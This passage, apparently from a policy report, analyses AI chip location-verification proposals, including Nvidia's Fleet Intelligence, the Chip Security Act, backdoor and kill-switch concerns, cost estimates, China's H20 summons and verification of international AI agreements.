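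Foster said he had not asked Nvidia's staff why the company was not voluntarily adopting tracking if it could. Less than three weeks after the interview was published, Nvidia announced that it would do so for one group of customers.

### A company's rule or a law?

Even if Nvidia now requires location checks on its own, a requirement from Congress would work differently, so Congress may still need to act. The last column of the table below follows the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, since the final text is not public.

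| Question | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Nvidia | The Commerce Department |
| Who sees the data? | The customer and Nvidia, and BIS during audits | Depends on Commerce's rule |
| Who can end it? | Nvidia | Congress, or Commerce by a waiver after notifying Congress |
| Which chipmakers must comply? | Only Nvidia | Any company whose data-centre chips fall in the controlled categories |

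Nvidia's main advantage is speed. The company already has working software and could tighten its requirements next month, whereas Commerce would have up to a year to write a rule. Nvidia can also fix a weakness as soon as somebody finds one, while the Act's basic requirement would remain based on the techniques available when it was enacted.

The disadvantage is that Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking. If 500 chips stopped responding, Nvidia would keep the buyer by deciding that the cause was probably a network fault, but might lose the buyer and attract another investigation by deciding that the chips were suspicious. Nvidia may still judge such cases honestly, especially while Congress is watching. But it wrote the requirement and could quietly relax it once the hearings are over, whereas Commerce would have to justify a waiver to Congress.

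A law would also cover Nvidia's competitors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Act applies to chips based on their export category, not their maker. Under Nvidia's requirement, a neocloud that dislikes reporting its location can buy chips from AMD instead. Nvidia would then lose sales without making smuggling much harder, and the more customers switched, the more reason it would have to drop the requirement. Applying the same rules to all American chip designers would remove that problem.

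The Act and Nvidia's present plan differ less in how they handle data. The CAIS Action Fund emphasises that under the Act companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. Nvidia might therefore run much the same system either way, with its customers' records on its own servers. If Commerce chose not to require reports of failed checks, BIS could know little more than it would under Nvidia's plan.

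Commerce could also accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as one way to comply with the Act. First, it should find out how the system measures location and test it. For example, it could work with a few owners to move some enrolled servers to another country without telling Nvidia, have the owners try to hide the move, and see how long Nvidia took to notice.

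## Would a location requirement create a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way to access a device, outside its owner's control. A location requirement does not have to create one. A chip that answers a timed challenge shows an outsider roughly where it is, but does not let the outsider read its data or change what it does. The larger dangers come from functions that a government might add later, especially a kill switch and software updates that owners cannot refuse. The Chip Security Act requires neither, though the June 2026 amendment does not forbid them.

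### The case against built-in controls

The best-known statement of the objection is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. David Reber, who wrote it, is the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published the post in early August 2025, days after China's internet regulator demanded an explanation of alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip. Reber also objected to American "pundits and policymakers" who wanted hardware that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge or consent.

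Reber argued that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If a chip's maker can shut it down with a command, a hacker who learns how to send that command can do the same. Engineers usually protect a system with several layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose everything. A kill switch bypasses those layers because it has to work whatever the owner has done to protect the machine. If it is part of the circuit, the owner cannot remove it. Reber compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

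He also thought requiring a kill switch would reverse a sensible policy. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Here the government would be ordering companies to add a weakness.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, applied a similar argument to the Chip Security Act, which Reber never mentioned. Chip designers sell the same models to American companies, the US government and its allies. A hacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might therefore learn where the chips in military or infrastructure systems are, and might even use the mechanism to disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw after Commerce updated its rules, and security teams would have to defend them for years.

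The centre also expected the Act to lead to a kill switch. The original bill required a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, and researchers had already proposed some. In January 2024 the think tank RAND suggested a chip that could do only a limited amount of processing on each licence, so its owner would have to keep renewing the licence. RAND also described a chip that could connect only to certain other chips.

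The centre concluded that American manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. That overstates a clause about a study, but the worry was reasonable because the original bill would also have obliged Commerce to require any mechanism it found appropriate.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the centre both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt voice and data and the government introduced in 1993. With each encrypted call, the chip sent a "Law Enforcement Access Field" containing a scrambled copy of that call's key. The government held the keys to unscramble it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, revealed a serious flaw in the design. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

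Blaze showed how users could send a fake access field, which let them keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The centre wrongly describes this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Exploiting it was more like a smuggler faking a chip's location than a hacker breaking into somebody else's machine.

The two systems also use keys differently. Officials could listen to a Clipper call only because the government stored secret keys that could decrypt it. A landmark server needs only a chip's public key, which it uses to check the chip's signature. Nobody with that key, including a thief who copied it from the server, could use it to decrypt the owner's data or sign in the chip's place.

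Clipper is more relevant as a warning about trust. Nvidia says users doubted the product simply because the government had access, and foreign buyers could similarly doubt chips with location checks.

### Four different functions

The word "backdoor" can cover several functions with very different risks. The last column of the table follows the June amendment.

| Function | New access it creates | Who holds the access | What an attacker could gain | Does the Act require it? |
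|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a timed challenge | Asking the chip for a signed reply | Whoever runs the landmark servers | The chip's rough location, and a way into the server if the software has a bug | Only if Commerce chooses this check |
| Reporting telemetry | Collecting automatic readings, such as power use | Usually the vendor and the customer | Clues about when and how the owner uses the chips | No |
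| Accepting remote updates | Changing the chip's software | Whoever controls the updates and the key that signs them | Possible control of the chip and its data | No |
| Being disabled remotely | Stopping or slowing the chip | Whoever sends the command or issues the licence | The power to cause an outage or demand a ransom | No |

Neither the random number in a timed challenge nor the chip's signed reply contains the owner's data. The main danger is a bug in the software that relays these messages, which a hacker might exploit to take over the server and look for the models and data on it.

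Every program that communicates over a network carries some risk of this kind, but a simple one carries less. The location program could accept only fixed-length numbers, contact only a short list of landmark servers, and run without permission to change anything else on the machine. If a site is too sensitive even for that, its owner could ask Commerce to accept audits instead.

Telemetry reveals more than a timed reply, though it adds little to a location check. The CAIS Action Fund points out that a chip's power use could show when a company is training AI models. If hackers broke into the cloud service behind Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, they might find these readings and a list of machines with outdated software and known flaws. The neoclouds that must now use Fleet Intelligence will therefore give Nvidia much more data than a timed check needs.

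Remote updates create a larger risk because they can change what the chip does. An attacker would normally need the vendor's signing key or a way to slip harmful code into an update before the vendor signed it. An attacker who controlled an update might be able to copy a company's AI models or stop its chips.

Data centres already install updates from Nvidia, so the vendor gains no new power over the machine if the owner decides when to install each one. The vendor would gain power from automatic updates that the owner could not refuse. Commerce might still have good reason to want them, because they would close newly discovered security holes much faster. The risk would then depend mostly on how well the vendor protected its updates.

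A remote shutdown could work by sending the chip a command to stop or by letting its licence run out. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that in 2025 Representative Bill Foster planned a bill requiring regulators to write rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He also wanted tracking, so critics can fairly worry that a tracking requirement could lead to remote shutdown.

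If chips rely on expiring licences, an attacker might be able to stop them without breaking into them, by blocking the computers that issue renewals. A smuggler who stole the key that signs the licences could keep banned chips running. A kill switch could therefore harm honest owners and still fail to stop a well-equipped smuggler.

Nvidia cites medical scanners and air-traffic radar as examples of equipment that runs on GPUs. Most such equipment is outside data centres, so the June amendment would not cover it. A hospital could still suffer if it relied on a cloud company whose chips shut down.

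### What the Act rules out

The original U.S. Senate bill required location verification but had no provisions on telemetry or remote updates. It directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" if the department later required stronger mechanisms. The June amendment from the U.S. House adds a requirement that Commerce prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks when it develops those mechanisms.

The amendment also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. This wording would help a company challenge a badly designed rule, because Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered it to accept a serious weakness.

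The June text of the Act does not require a kill switch, but it does not ban one either, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates the Act's protections when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. If Congress wants a ban, it could write that Commerce "may not require" a kill switch under this Act or any other export law.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy is right that Americans and foreign buyers use the same chips, but this matters less if the check is only software. The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so an American data centre could leave the location program off its servers. It could not remove a feature built into the chip, which is one reason the clause on physical changes to hardware is useful.

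### How supporters answer the objection

The chips already contain much of what a timed check needs. Transformer quotes James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, as saying that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors have the necessary key. Major cloud companies already use attestation to check their machines. The CAIS Action Fund therefore argues that location software would extend an existing system without adding new hardware flaws.

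That is a good answer to the claim that Congress would be ordering a new circuit with a backdoor, but it is weaker on software. A company that uses attestation for its own protection can switch it off when somebody finds a bug, while one that must prove its location to a regulator might have to keep the software running until the vendor fixes the bug. Commerce could reduce this risk by letting owners pause the check and accept an inspection instead.

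The key theft that Tee and Happel worry about is mainly a problem for the regulator, because extracting a key takes physical access to the chip. A smuggler could extract the key from his own chip and use it to fake the chip's location, but a hacker in another country could not extract an honest owner's key.

A timed reply also does not reveal what the chip is computing. The CAIS Action Fund says the software could not see which models a chip is training or what data it is processing. At most, if replies always arrived later when the chip was busy, the delay might suggest how heavily the owner was using it. That should not happen if a separate part of the chip handled the replies.

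Owners would not have to trust the vendor on all this if it published the code, as Nvidia has done for the Fleet Intelligence agent. An outside expert could check whether the program can accept commands. The owner could then compile the published code and compare the result with the program on the server. But much of the GPU's firmware is proprietary, so publishing the agent's code would not settle every doubt about the chip.

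Openness is only part of the answer. The CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access", but US officials announced the Clipper chip's access publicly, and people still objected because the government could listen to their calls. A better test is how much power an outsider gets over the data or the machine, and whether the owner can refuse it. By that test, a timed reply is a small intrusion because it reveals only a location, but it is still an intrusion if it is compulsory.

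Supporters also point out that ordinary iPhones have location functions, as AI Frontiers reports. Reber answered this comparison by writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The CAIS Action Fund quotes that sentence in defence of the Act but leaves out the word "optional", which matters because the Act might make such software compulsory. But Nvidia has now made its own location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which makes it harder for the company to argue that only optional software is safe.

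### Risks that a narrow check would keep

Even a simple location check creates records that others would want to steal. A foreign intelligence agency could use a complete chip register to find large AI data centres, including some that allied governments would rather keep secret. Competitors could learn how many chips each company had. The register would be more sensitive than the timed replies because it could contain exact locations and owners' names.

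The CAIS Action Fund expects the location data to stay with companies, which would limit government surveillance, but hackers could still steal it. Collecting less data would reduce that risk. A landmark server needs a chip's public key and a time limit for its site, but not the customer's name or street address. Those details could stay in a separate system, and the operator could delete old results once BIS no longer needed them.

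CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports. This would avoid asking a chipmaker to judge its own customers. CSET would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Both ideas would make missing chips easier to find but could put more valuable records in one place, so the third party would need very good security as well as independence.

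Vendors' keys would also be targets. A smuggler who had the key that certifies genuine chips could make an ordinary computer in Singapore pass as an Nvidia GPU. That would defeat the location check but not expose an honest owner's data. A stolen key for signing updates would be far worse for owners. Vendors need to protect both keys whether or not Congress passes the Act, but compulsory location checks would give smugglers a new reason to try to steal the certification key.

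Customers also have to trust the vendor. Reber's assurance that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors may well be true, but an outsider cannot confirm it by reading the agent's code alone. Independent tests can find flaws but cannot prove that none remain. Foreign governments also have to worry that Nvidia must obey American law, which could change.

Location software would also make it easier to add other functions later. If every data centre in Malaysia had to run an approved program and keep it updated, a new rule could order the vendor to collect workload data through the same program, and the change might need only an update. The June amendment lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms after further study, and Foster still wants licences to operate chips. A clear ban on adding a kill switch would help, as would a rule that owners must approve each update. Congress could repeal either one,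 but would have to do so openly.

### China's summons over the H20

China's government has already used American location-check proposals against Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese data centres to stay within the US export rules, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the Trump administration had allowed the company to resume selling the chip in China about two weeks before the summons.

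In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips as one reason for concern. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had "mature" technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

The statement included no test result, suspect code or example of anyone tracking or disabling an H20. Even Xinhua, China's official news agency, called the risks "alleged" in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee at China's industry ministry, defended the summons the next day as normal international practice. But he too spoke of what would happen "if" the chips had backdoor risks, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

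The lawmakers' proposals are weak evidence that the H20 has a backdoor, since members of Congress were asking for a tracking requirement because exported chips did not have to meet one. The claim that the technology is mature is more plausible for location checks than for remote shutdown. A small team had shown that an H100 could take part in a timed check by signing a reply. But this does not show that anyone can switch off the chip, and the regulator offered no evidence that anyone could.

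Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Reber's post followed within a week. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. The summons did not establish that Nvidia had broken any law or that the H20 was unsafe.

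CSIS calls the affair an early example of how "embedded security features" can provoke a backlash. It expects that some buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for chips with less American oversight. Nobody had shown that the H20 contained a hidden tracking feature, and the regulator was reacting, at least in part, to what American politicians wanted to add to future chips. The proposals may therefore make some foreign customers distrust Nvidia before Commerce writes any rule, and the same suspicion could arise if location checks are discussed in treaty talks. Nvidia could let foreign laboratories inspect its location software, but Chinese officials would still need a way to confirm that the chips they bought were running the same code.

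## What would the checks cost, and who would pay?

Running location checks would cost at most about $150 a year per chip, according to published estimates, and each chip costs more than $25,000. But there seem to be no published estimates for inspections, following up alerts, or the requirement's total cost to companies. The industry worries more about lost sales, and there seems to be no published estimate of those either.

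### Servers, software and staff

The lowest estimate is from IAPS, which in 2024 thought that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. IAPS called these per-server figures "extremely tentative". At those prices, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, which might leave little of the $1 million to pay the engineers who run the network. Placing many servers in each important city would make a chip's location harder to fake, but IAPS warned that it would raise the cost significantly.

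Transformer gives a much higher estimate, which it also credits to IAPS, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. It does not explain why its running cost per server is about four times the top figure in the 2024 report. Renting existing servers, as the H100 demonstration did through Google's cloud service, could save money.

Transformer also says that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million. This may be a misunderstanding, because IAPS gave the same figure for the whole system. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia.

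The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost of the version that the House committee passed in March. The office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million by 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The office does not mention landmark servers, or staff to inspect data centres and investigate chips that stop responding.

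The table spreads each estimate over 100,000 chips, about the number that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already covers.

| Direct cost | Published estimate | Estimate from | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small server network, including software | Under $1 million over several years | IAPS | Under $10 in total |
| Large server network | $2.5–12.5 million a year | Transformer, crediting IAPS | $25–125 a year |
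| Firmware update | Under $1 million | Transformer, crediting IAPS | Under $10, once |
| Extra BIS staff | $12 million by 2031 | Congressional Budget Office | About $24 a year |
| Inspections | None found | – | Unknown |
| Following up alerts | None found | – | Unknown |
| Work by chip owners | None found | – | Unknown |

Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI hardware can cost more than $25,000 per GPU. The largest server network and the extra BIS staff would cost about $149 per chip each year, which is 0.6% of that price, or about 3% over five years. The cost per chip would probably be much lower, because the Act would cover far more than the 100,000 chips this estimate assumes. If the system covered a million chips, the same budget would come to about $15 per chip each year.

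### The costs of inspections and false alarms

Inspection costs depend more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Suppose a visit costs $50,000, including travel and the inspectors' preparation. That is $10 per chip at a data centre with 5,000 chips, but $1,000 per chip, or 4% of the chip's price, at a site with 50. A rule that relied on inspections would be much more expensive per chip for small customers, unless BIS visited only a random sample of them.

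If a report in The Information is right, inspectors would have to return to data centres they had already checked, and the cost would recur. The publication reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had used chips that passed an inspection in a foreign data centre before someone dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. The report is cited by two supporters of the Act, the location-technology company GeoComply and an advocacy group called the American Security Fund.

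Automatic checks also need staff to investigate alerts. Suppose 300 of 100,000 chips stop responding each month with no immediate explanation, and each takes an investigator four hours. That is 1,200 hours of work a month, enough for seven or eight full-time staff. At the Congressional Budget Office's rate, they would cost about $1.8 million a year, or $18 per chip. The time per chip would vary, since an investigator might account for 50 chips with one phone call but could spend a week visiting a single suspicious site.

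Chip owners would also have to let the messages through their firewalls, as the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out. This is probably a small job for a company with its own network engineers, but a bank or a defence contractor might need a security review first.

### What the chip industry objects to

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. According to Transformer, they asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, and warned that the requirements could "come at too great a cost" without achieving their goals.

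The Semiconductor Industry Association restated its opposition in March 2026, this time in a public statement by its president, John Neuffer. *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) says the association's members strongly oppose smuggling but cannot support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Neuffer added that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips.

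A new hardware feature could be "costly". Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and a company that had to wait for a redesign could lose a whole generation of foreign sales. But the Act does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware, and IAPS thought a system that used existing chips might be ready in as little as six months. Even without a redesign, if the location software for a new chip were not ready at launch, exports might have to wait while American customers received their chips.

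The phrase "blanket mandates" for "on-chip mechanisms" fairly describes the bill as introduced, but not the version that the committee passed three weeks after the statement, because Commerce could satisfy that version with audits. Commerce would choose the method, though it could let companies decide. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, therefore overstates companies' freedom when it argues that they could choose whichever method suited them. Commerce's decision matters for costs because a large cloud company might prefer software, while a firm with one small data centre that it keeps offline might prefer a yearly visit.

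### Would the checks help companies sell more chips?

Supporters reply that better checks would increase exports. Commerce now refuses or delays some sales because it cannot be sure where the chips will end up. If a seller could show that a customer in Malaysia still had the chips it had already bought, Commerce would have less reason to hold up the next order. IAPS thinks this could reduce the need for bans or licence requirements that cover whole countries.

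Six companies, including GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made the same argument in a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets.

The signatories would probably benefit from the Act, as NBC News notes. One of them, GeoComply, already sells location checks to firms such as FanDuel and Amazon Prime Video, which are allowed to offer their services only in certain places. The signatories may know better than most whether the technology works, but they don't export chips, so their forecast of chip sales deserves less weight.

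In November 2025, Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At $25,000 per chip, each approval was worth up to $875 million, 70 times the highest yearly cost estimate for landmark servers. So the checks could pay for themselves by making even one such sale possible. However, Commerce approved these sales without the Act, and may have done so for diplomatic reasons.

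The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, expects the Act to increase the number of licences that BIS denies, though it does not estimate by how many. Both predictions could come true if BIS refused suspicious buyers more often and approved larger orders from trusted ones. But the Act would require the checks without requiring Commerce to relax any controls in return. Huizenga's June amendment (2026) would have Commerce develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms. The most useful incentive might be a deadline for deciding on a licence when all of the buyer's existing chips have passed the checks.

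### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

One objection is that the checks would lose sales for American chipmakers, because foreign buyers would dislike being monitored and buy from someone else, probably Huawei. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, argues that the Act would raise doubts about American technology and push away the countries the United States wants as customers. It recommends giving BIS more money and staff instead. BIS needs both, but even with more inspectors it would still need a way to choose which of thousands of sites to visit.

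If the Act cost American companies 1% of a million foreign chip sales, they would lose $250 million in revenue at $25,000 per chip. That is 20 times the highest estimate of yearly server costs, so even a small drop in sales would cost more than all the equipment.

Buyers are more likely to switch suppliers if they have good alternatives. Chinese companies have the best access to Chinese chips, and their government has already questioned the security of Nvidia's. But American controls already bar them from buying Nvidia's best products, so the sales most at risk are of weaker chips such as the H200. American cloud companies with data centres abroad have little reason to switch, since written confirmation might be enough for them.

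Neoclouds and state-backed companies in Southeast Asia and the Gulf are harder to predict. Since the Act would also cover AMD's chips, these buyers' main alternative would be Huawei. But Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese chips were far behind in quality and scale. China was trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026, but Chinese developers wanted far more than the country's factories could make. Until that changes, Huawei will have few chips to spare for a large customer in Malaysia. The argument will become stronger if Chinese chips improve and become plentiful.

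There is little sign so far that controls have left Nvidia short of customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that demand for its chips still exceeded supply at the end of November 2026. Nvidia could make neoclouds name their customers before it allocated any chips, and take the chips back if a data centre fell behind schedule. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can offer a lost customer's chips to the next company in the queue, but it would lose more if supply caught up.

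Some cloud companies are losing business, but mainly because of limits on whom they may serve. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes a complaint that Nvidia's demand for 51% non-Chinese revenue "will definitely hurt business". The delayed or cancelled cloud deals that SemiAnalysis counted came after the remote access rule, so they are also weak evidence of how buyers feel about location checks.

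Nvidia's location requirement for foreign neoclouds could provide better evidence, but it dates only from 30 November. It also came less than two weeks after the remote access rule took effect, so a fall in Nvidia's foreign sales could be due to either. Comparing Nvidia with AMD would help, because the remote access rule applies to both companies' chips but only Nvidia's customers have to use Fleet Intelligence. If foreign neoclouds moved their orders from Nvidia to AMD and other foreign buyers did not, the location requirement would be a likely cause. If orders for both companies' chips fell together, the remote access rule would be a better explanation.

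The effect might not show up in total sales while customers are waiting for chips. It would show up sooner in cancelled orders and a shorter waiting list. Growth in Huawei's sales outside China would be the most direct evidence for the industry's argument, especially if buyers chose Huawei when they could have bought Nvidia chips at a similar price.

### Who would bear the costs?

For chipmakers, most of the cost comes at the start, when they write the software and set up a service to check the replies. Nvidia has already done much of this. It is also adding a vice president for intelligence and national security work, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Huang told senators that Nvidia invests "significantly" in trade compliance but gave no figure. A smaller designer would have to build a similar system with far fewer sales to pay for it, so the Act could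 give Nvidia an advantage over new competitors. Sharing one network of landmark servers would reduce that advantage.

Resellers would mostly face paperwork, though a small one might also have to wait weeks for payment while Commerce asked about a customer's earlier chips. The Congressional Budget Office counts the Act's power to demand information from companies without export licences as a private-sector mandate, but expects the companies to have the information already. It puts their costs below $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats a mandate's costs as large. That upper limit excludes the Act's main cost, which is what exporters would spend on location checks. The office did not estimate that spending because it does not count conditions on export licences as mandates.

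Foreign cloud companies would install the software, answer questions about chips that stopped reporting, and let inspectors in. Honest companies would pay for these checks too, and a false alarm that delayed a delivery could cost them far more than the software. They would gain most if Commerce actually approved their orders faster.

The US government would pay for BIS's staff and perhaps for the landmark servers, unless Commerce told the chipmakers to provide them. The ten employees in the official estimate would add about $2.4 million a year to BIS's costs. The agency recently spent $55 million a year on enforcing export controls. Too few staff could also hurt exporters. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that shortages of export-control staff had added to concerns about the competitiveness of American chip companies. If Congress required the checks but did not fund staff to read the results,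 honest buyers would pay to prove where their chips were and still wait just as long for their licences.

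## What would an AI safety agreement have to verify?

Each party to an AI safety agreement would have to confirm that the others have declared all their large groups of AI chips and use those chips only as the agreement allows. Location checks help verify the declarations. To check how the chips are used, the parties would need to know what the chips are computing, and most of the technical methods for finding out are unfinished. Both tasks are harder than catching smugglers because the suspected cheater is a government.

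### Four possible promises

No such agreement exists yet, so researchers start from examples of what states might promise. Several of these promises would limit training, the process of repeatedly adjusting a model until it performs well. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. "Frontier" training means training the most capable models.

| Promise | What others must confirm about location | What others must confirm about use |
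|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | No undeclared group of chips is large enough for such a run | How many operations each declared run took, and that several small runs were not parts of a big one |
| No undeclared data centres | How many chips the country has, where they are, and that none are missing | Nothing |
| Safety tests before a model's release | No undeclared chips are running an untested model | The developer released the same model that it tested, and the model passed |
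| A halt to frontier training | No undeclared group of chips is large enough for frontier training | Declared chips are idle or doing permitted work |

Verifying safety tests depends least on location. A state would not have to reveal where all its chips were to prove that one named model had passed, only to prove that it had no other powerful model in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a warning that applies to every promise: a state can follow a technical rule exactly and still be dangerous if the rule is a poor measure of the danger.

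A halt might also need limits on research, because a better training method lets a developer reach the same result with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states could check such limits, and acknowledges that this kind of work could also help people evade them. A chip register would help little in checking them, because a few researchers can test a new idea on a small number of chips.

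Suppose a country has made or imported 1 million AI chips. It declares 950,000 of them at named sites and proves that it has destroyed another 30,000. Inspectors can count the chips at the declared sites, but 20,000 are still missing, and monitoring those sites won't show what the missing chips are doing. How many chips exist, where they are and whether any are hidden are all questions about location. The inspectors also have to verify how the 950,000 declared chips are used, which means finding out what they are computing and whether that matches what the owners declared.

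Baker and colleagues divide the same job into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work happened as described;
- confirm that this work obeyed the rules;
- confirm that the declared data centres did no other large jobs;
- confirm that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

Only the search for hidden chips is about location, but a state that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing misuse of a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the state would build a hidden one, and the overall chance of detecting cheating would be about 30%.

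### Two ways to track chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first published in November 2024, sets out two ways to track chips: inspections and on-chip mechanisms.

Under an inspection scheme, each country would declare the data centres that hold its AI chips and keep a register of the chips. Foreign inspectors would visit and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. Since a state could move chips between visits, cameras might have to watch them all the time, with guards checking what leaves the site. Inspections need no new technology, so states could begin soon, but they would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable buildings. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would reduce the work, and the owners could still use them over a network.

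With on-chip mechanisms, each chip would prove its own location, for example through delay-based checks, so inspectors would need much less access. But the chip would have to keep its private key secret from a state, and according to the 2024 study, mechanisms secure enough for that were at least two years away.

It also described a faster option for existing chips. Technicians would fit a small secure processor beside each chip and seal both in a case that would respond to tampering, for example by destroying the chip. The processor could be simple because it would do no AI work. Development might take one to two years, and making and fitting the devices another year. The technicians would need access to every chip, so they would have to find the chips first.

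The two-year minimum has now passed, but the mechanisms do not seem to be ready. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they knew of no significant progress and expected development to take another two to five years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated most of the hardware mechanisms best suited to a treaty as either speculative or needing more research. Nvidia has since made its location software compulsory for some customers, but this does not show that a chip's key would be safe from a government laboratory.

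New chips are much easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. But millions of chips have already left the factory, and nobody has a complete record of where they went.

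### How small a hidden data centre would matter?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a treaty do. They cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located the data centres for only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for.

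Satellites can help detect large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look odd on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and a data centre with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, outsiders could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

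Whether such a site could break the treaty depends on the treaty's limit on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap the size of a run: one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, using Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

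| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 117 days |

A training limit of 10²⁷ operations is easier to verify than a limit of 10²⁴, but it permits much more powerful models. Satellites would find most sites capable of exceeding the higher limit in a year or two, whereas a state could exceed the lower one in under two weeks with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building.

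It would also become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 4 × 10²⁵, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in about six weeks instead of three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller sites, unless they also slowed research into more efficient training. A state could make the search harder by splitting one training run among several small sites.

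### Six layers of verification

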